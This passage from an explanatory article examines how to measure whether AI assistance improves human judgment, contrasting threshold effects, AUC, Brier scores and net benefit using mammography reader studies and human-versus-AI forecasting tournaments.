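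Averaging across AI systems causes the same problem. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined nine studies whose researchers had chosen thresholds in different ways. Sensitivity and specificity were correlated at −0.75 across the studies, as one would expect if some systems were set more strictly than others. The review therefore modelled the two rates together and estimated a sensitivity of 73.3% at a specificity of 92.4%.

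### Inconsistency is still a loss for patients

Patients don't usually choose their doctor by threshold. In the two-person example, if a patient has the disease and their case falls in band B, the lenient person catches it and the strict one misses it. If chance decides who sees each patient, the clinic on average catches 132.5 positive cases and raises 210 false alarms. An AI with one threshold would really do better.

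The inconsistency is also hard to defend as a difference of values. Passing over band B makes sense only if a miss counts as less than 1.2 false positives, and flagging band D only if it counts as more than 8, so no single weighting justifies both policies. If a miss counts as 4 false positives, the weighted errors total 480 on average for the two people and 360 for an AI that flags bands A to C.

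But the two people could also reduce the cost to 360 by agreeing to flag bands A to C themselves. Their disagreement does add to the cost, but that is a reason to set a common standard, with or without an AI. Some variation may also be worth keeping. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues note that it can reflect useful differences in knowledge and experience, although people often see consistency as part of a fair procedure.

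A hospital deciding whether to replace its current staff with an AI should compare the AI with the group average, weighted by how many cases each person handles. A researcher asking whether the AI can tell positive from negative cases better than people can should instead compare the AI's ROC curve with each person's results, or with a summary curve for the group.

### When advice brings thresholds together

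AI advice could improve a group's average just by making people's thresholds more alike. Suppose that after seeing the AI's output, the strict person flags bands A and B and the lenient person flags bands A to C:

| | Unaided: caught | Unaided: false positives | Assisted: caught | Assisted: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict person | 80 | 20 | 130 | 80 |
| Lenient person | 185 | 400 | 160 | 200 |
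| Average | 132.5 | 210 | 145 | 140 |

The group now catches more positive cases and raises fewer false alarms, and the d' of its average point rises from about 1.1 to 1.5, though both people rank the cases exactly as before. Moving one person's threshold can't improve both sensitivity and specificity, but a group's average can improve on both when its members' thresholds move closer together. So an assisted group's higher average d' isn't enough to show that anyone has become better at telling positive cases from negative ones.

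Individual results can rule out this explanation. In the fetal ultrasound study by Morisset and colleagues, 10 of the 13 physicians improved on both rates, so they can't simply have moved along their own curves.

There is little direct evidence on whether advice brings people's thresholds closer together. Researchers more often measure how much people agree, using kappa, which is 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

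| Judgment | Kappa unaided | Kappa assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy or follow-up for calcium deposits on mammograms | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Hip fracture in children | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Dense or non-dense breast tissue | 0.77 | 0.96 |

In *Potential of computer-aided diagnosis to reduce variability in radiologists' interpretations of mammograms* (2001), ten radiologists assessed 104 patients. All ten agreed on 13% of patients without the computer's estimate and on 32% with it. But the spread of their AUCs also fell by 46%, so their skill had become more alike, regardless of any change in their thresholds. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, the three less experienced clinicians' average AUC rose from 0.735 to 0.818. People normally agree more often when they become more accurate or when they copy the same wrong advice.

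The breast density result in *Mammographic Breast Density Model Using Semi-Supervised Learning Reduces Inter-/Intra-Reader Variability* probably reflects something closer to a pure change in threshold. Density varies continuously, so two readers can see the same tissue and disagree only about where "dense" begins.

In the bowel X-ray study by Lee and colleagues, most of the resident's improvement with AI was in discrimination, although the result resembles convergence. The resident had raised far more false alarms than the other two readers, but raised about as many as they did when using AI. The resident's sensitivity fell only slightly, whereas a stricter threshold alone would almost certainly have lost many more true positives.

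Advice doesn't always make people more consistent. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* found that radiologists were about as consistent with their own earlier scores with AI as without it, although an earlier study of the same software had found better agreement between readers. According to research cited in *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), judges in Virginia varied widely in whether and how they followed a risk tool's recommendations. In Kentucky, judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar White defendants. If strict judges ignore lenient advice and lenient judges accept it, the tool could push their thresholds further apart.

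People may also become more consistent without seeing an AI's answer. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 643 people to estimate apartment prices and then review their estimates. Those who saw a machine's estimates became more accurate and more consistent with each other than those who only reviewed their own answers. So did people who reviewed pairs of apartments that they had ranked differently from most people, though the effects were smaller. Prices aren't yes-or-no predictions, but a reader study could include a similar control group that gets a shared standard for flagging cases and no AI. If that group improved as much as the assisted one, the benefit of AI assistance would probably have come from consistency.

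## What do measures without a threshold show?

Many reader studies report the area under the ROC curve (AUC) because it doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case, with a tie counting as half.

In the example with ten women, the four with cancer had scores of 90, 75, 60 and 35, and the six without it had scores of 70, 45, 30, 20, 10 and 5. Pairing each woman with cancer with each woman without it gives 24 pairs. The woman with cancer has the higher score in 21 of them, so the AUC is 21/24, or 0.875. The same calculation for the AI in the 1,000-case example uses 160,000 pairs and gives an AUC of 0.85.

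Researchers calculate an AUC for people from their ratings, treating each rating in turn as the threshold. Radiologists often use BI-RADS, a standard scale on which 1 means a normal mammogram and 5 means almost certain cancer. A scale this short gives only a few points on the curve, and joining them with straight lines usually encloses slightly less area than a smooth curve. This puts people at a small disadvantage against an AI that scores from 0 to 100.

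### A higher AUC without better decisions

The AUC is also the average TPR across all FPRs from 0% to 100%. A clinic that would never accept an FPR above 10% uses only a tenth of that range, but the other nine tenths still count toward the AUC.

Suppose a new version of the AI in the 1,000-case example scores the negative cases exactly as before but moves some of the positive ones:

| Band of AI scores | Positive cases, old version | Positive cases, new version | Negative cases, both versions |
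|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 20 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| C | 30 | 60 | 120 |
| D | 25 | 15 | 200 |
| E | 15 | 5 | 400 |

The AUC rises from 0.85 to 0.88, but a clinic that follows up bands A and B now catches 120 positive cases instead of 130, with the same 80 false alarms. The new version moves more positive cases out of bands D and E, but only into band C, which the clinic does not follow up.

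People's ratings can change in the same way. If a radiologist raises her rating of a cancer from 4 to 5 because of an AI's advice, her AUC may go up, even though she would have recalled the woman anyway.

### Four radiologists and the cases they were unsure about

*Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* has a good example of AUC and decisions diverging. Four radiologists in Iran, with two to five years' experience of mammography, each read 300 cases, a fifth of them with cancer. They rated each case, saw the AI's marks and risk score, and could then revise their rating. They could also label a case as uncertain.

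The researchers then calculated the results of combining the radiologists' assessments with the AI's in two ways. In the first, the AI decided only the cases that the radiologist had called uncertain. In the second, which the researchers call the union, the more suspicious of the two assessments stood unless the radiologist had rated the breast as normal.

| | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
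| Unaided radiologists | 0.830 | 67.3% | 87.3% |
| Assisted radiologists | 0.840 | 70.5% | 86.5% |
| AI decides uncertain cases | 0.843 | 70.5% | 91.1% |
| Union | 0.884 | 83.9% | 81.5% |
| AI alone | 0.881 | 80.6% | 75.4% |

(The abstract credits the union with a specificity of 91.1%, but the paper's recall rates show that this figure belongs to the row above. The text also gives the AI alone an AUC of 0.859, which doesn't match the table of results.)

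Assistance raised the AUC by about one point, a statistically significant gain. The radiologists' decisions changed little, with sensitivity up by three points and specificity down by one. On a stricter count of the uncertain readings, sensitivity rose from 54.8% to 59.0% and specificity fell from 83.6% to 82.4%.

Compared with ordinary assistance, letting the AI decide the uncertain cases added almost nothing to the AUC, but it removed about a third of the false alarms and found just as many cancers. The union and the AI alone also had nearly equal AUCs, although the union had higher sensitivity and specificity. A hospital that compared only AUCs would have missed both differences.

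The least experienced radiologist labelled 22.6% of readings uncertain and gained two points of AUC from assistance, while the other three gained one point or less. Four readers are too few to draw a firm conclusion from this. The researchers also excluded cases that expert radiologists had called "probably benign", the ones most likely to leave a junior radiologist unsure, so uncertainty may be more common in a real clinic.

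### Scoring the probabilities themselves

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If an AI halved every probability it gave, its AUC would stay the same, although a patient might well choose differently at a 40% risk than at an 80% risk.

The Brier score tests the probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

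Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Suppose three people forecast the same ten events. They all think the same five are likely and the other five are unlikely. Four of the first five happen, and so does one of the other five.

| Forecaster | Says for likely events | Says for unlikely events | AUC | Brier score |
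|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 80% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Overconfident | 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Timid | 60% | 40% | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Calibration means that events given a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time. Suppose eight of ten events happen. A well-calibrated forecaster who gave each event 80% has a squared error of 0.04 on the eight that happened and 0.64 on the two that didn't, which averages 0.16. An overconfident forecaster who gave each event 100% has no error on the eight and the largest possible error, 1, on the other two, which averages 0.20.

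For a group of events that all get the same probability q, of which a share r happen, the score is:

(q − r)² + r(1 − r)

The left-hand term penalizes poor calibration. The other term shrinks as a forecaster gets better at sorting events into groups where nearly all or nearly none happen. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that scores of this kind reward both good calibration and good sorting, and discourage unjustified confidence. Someone who is always certain and right 70% of the time scores 0.30, which is worse than the score for saying 50% to everything.

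The AUC and the Brier score can therefore give different answers about whether assistance helped. Suppose the well-calibrated forecaster starts using an AI. She becomes right about 82% of the events that happen and 82% of those that don't, up from 80%, but she gives every forecast as 0% or 100%. Her AUC rises from 0.80 to 0.82, while her Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.18. If the timid forecaster instead learned from the AI to say 80% and 20%, his Brier score would improve from 0.20 to 0.16 and his AUC would stay the same.

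AI systems have calibration problems too. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, found that language models hedge, and might give 60% to an event whose true probability is 85%. They corrected this with Platt scaling, which adjusts the log-odds:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

Researchers fit a and b to past questions. With a at 3.4 and b at 0, the timid forecaster's 60% and 40% become 80% and 20%. The forecasts stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. An AI could have a worse Brier score than people before this step and a better one after it, even though the step adds no new information about the events.

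Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable, because rare events are easy to score well on. Someone who knows only the base rate and always predicts it scores 0.25 if half the events happen, 0.16 if a fifth do, and 0.008 if 8 in 1,000 do.

### Do assistants improve people's forecasts?

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 online participants forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, such as the rouble's exchange rate and the number of commercial flights on a given day. One group could consult GPT-4-Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Another group could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had a much weaker model instructed not to forecast.

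Each forecast's error was its distance from the true value, scaled to make the six questions comparable. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the good assistant (24% lower) and 0.64 with the deliberately bad one (28% lower). The difference between the two assistants wasn't statistically significant.

One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, strongly affected these figures. People with the good assistant did slightly worse on it than the control group, and when the researchers asked the assistant directly, it gave a forecast that was 49% too low. Without that question, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%.

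Schoenegger and colleagues gave the control group a chatbot too, so that all the groups would put in similar effort. The study therefore doesn't measure the gain over having no AI. It's odd that a deliberately biased assistant helped so much. Perhaps people mainly needed a rough idea of the size of an unfamiliar number. If so, the result may not carry over to yes-or-no questions, where answers can't be off by a factor of a thousand.

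*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) used yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, where people bet real money on events. The pilot study put 78 people from Berkeley, California, in teams of three. Each team discussed ten questions, with or without a language model, and then each person entered a forecast. Ming afterwards sorted the assisted people by how they had used the AI. The scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100.

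| Forecaster | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 35 | 14.7 |
| Assisted, mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Assisted, used the AI to check a guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| Assisted, reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | | 5.5 |
| Market price | | 3.5 |

Of the 42 assisted people, 33 were in groups that did worse than the AI alone. The nine who reasoned with it scored close to the market. The average score for all 42 works out to 13.6, barely better than the unaided score, so reporting only the average would have hidden the large differences between groups. The people who used the AI to check a guess scored worse than they would have by answering 50% every time, so they must have made many confident mistakes.

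General cognitive ability predicted who did well without the AI, but not who did well with it. People who reasoned with the AI scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and taking other people's perspectives.

This pilot is weak evidence. The groups are small, and people in the same team discussed the same questions, so their results aren't independent. Ming dropped one participant for having a negative Brier score, an impossible value. The unaided scores are also strangely alike, with a standard deviation that works out to less than one point. Each person answered only ten questions, so luck should spread the scores much more widely. For the well-calibrated forecaster in the earlier example, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7.6 points.

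A third experiment, in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), measured only ranking. People and language models predicted which live Kickstarter projects would raise the most money. Human evaluators' rank correlations with the actual outcomes ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, where 1 means a perfect order and 0 means no relation. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74 and put nearly four in five pairs of projects in the right order. Teams of people and AI didn't beat it. Because it was the best of several models, luck may have raised its score a little, but its lead over the people was large.

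### How good is the AI alone?

To show synergy, assisted forecasters have to beat the AI alone, and that has become much harder. Alur and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.1076 for their system on 498 questions, against 0.1110 for the median superforecaster forecast and 0.1451 for the public's. On 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, the system scored 0.1258 and the market price scored 0.1106. Combining the two gave more accurate forecasts than either alone, so the AI's forecasts contained information that the market price did not, even though they were less accurate.

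In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction platforms. But the institute had last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024 and used a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems.

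Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas they normally do best in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but this objection is fair, and so is its other one, that some AI systems may be repeating market prices. *The copier line*, a re-analysis of the benchmark, found that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than they would have by copying the market price they were given. Only a Cassi entry and the superforecasters' median beat the price on an individual test, and neither result remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

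The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same new questions. A score of 0 means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the latest result, published on December 1 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), the professionals' lead was far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

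Measures without a threshold can also give different answers. In the spring tournament, according to Metaculus, the professionals had the better score on 64% of the 99 questions, but the average was close to a tie because many of the bots' wins were larger. Rankings can also mislead, depending on which entrants are included. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in an open tournament that spring, but also 33rd of the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions.

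On questions that resolve within a few months, AI alone is now about level with the best human forecasters, and far ahead of the volunteers in most experiments on assistance. The human forecasters in these comparisons may also have used AI. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that top forecasters already use it to find information and to supplement their own analysis. If the professionals in the Metaculus tournament did so, then even elite forecasters with AI assistance only tied with AI alone.

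### Between one threshold and all of them

The Brier score has no threshold, but it is equivalent to an average over every threshold. Suppose that at a threshold of t, the penalty is t for a false positive and 1 − t for a miss, so a miss counts (1 − t)/t times as much as a false positive. If someone turned a set of probabilities into yes or no at every threshold from 0% to 100% and averaged the penalties, the result would be exactly half the Brier score.

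Half of those thresholds are above 50%, where a miss counts for less than a false alarm. A miss counts for more than 99 times as much as a false alarm at only one in a hundred of them, although some of the surveys on cancer screening found ratios well beyond that. A good Brier score may therefore be a poor guide to how useful predictions are for a screening clinic's decisions.

A compromise is to report net benefit (true positives minus discounted false positives) over a range of cost ratios, as Vickers and colleagues did for prostate biopsies. In the Iranian mammography study, the published rates imply that about 11% of readings involved a cancer. That gives these net benefits per 1,000 readings, with the best in each column in bold:

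| | Cost ratio 2 | Cost ratio 5 | Cost ratio 10 | Cost ratio 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided radiologists | 19 | 53 | 65 | 70 |
| Assisted radiologists | 20 | 55 | 67 | 73 |
| AI decides uncertain cases | **40** | **64** | 72 | 76 |
| Union | 13 | 62 | **78** | **86** |
| AI alone | −18 | 47 | 69 | 80 |

At a cost ratio of 20, the five arrangements rank in the same order as their AUCs. At a ratio of 2, the union and the AI alone, which had the highest AUCs, rank last. Assisted radiologists do slightly better than unaided ones in every column, but they are never the best choice.

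The union becomes the better of the two combinations when a missed cancer is counted as at least about 6 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 8 readings in 1,000 involved a cancer, as in ordinary screening, and the error rates stayed the same, a missed cancer would have to count as about 90 times as bad.

The table shows the radiologists' performance only at the operating point they used. Researchers who have ratings can allow for this by finding the best threshold for each arrangement at each cost ratio.
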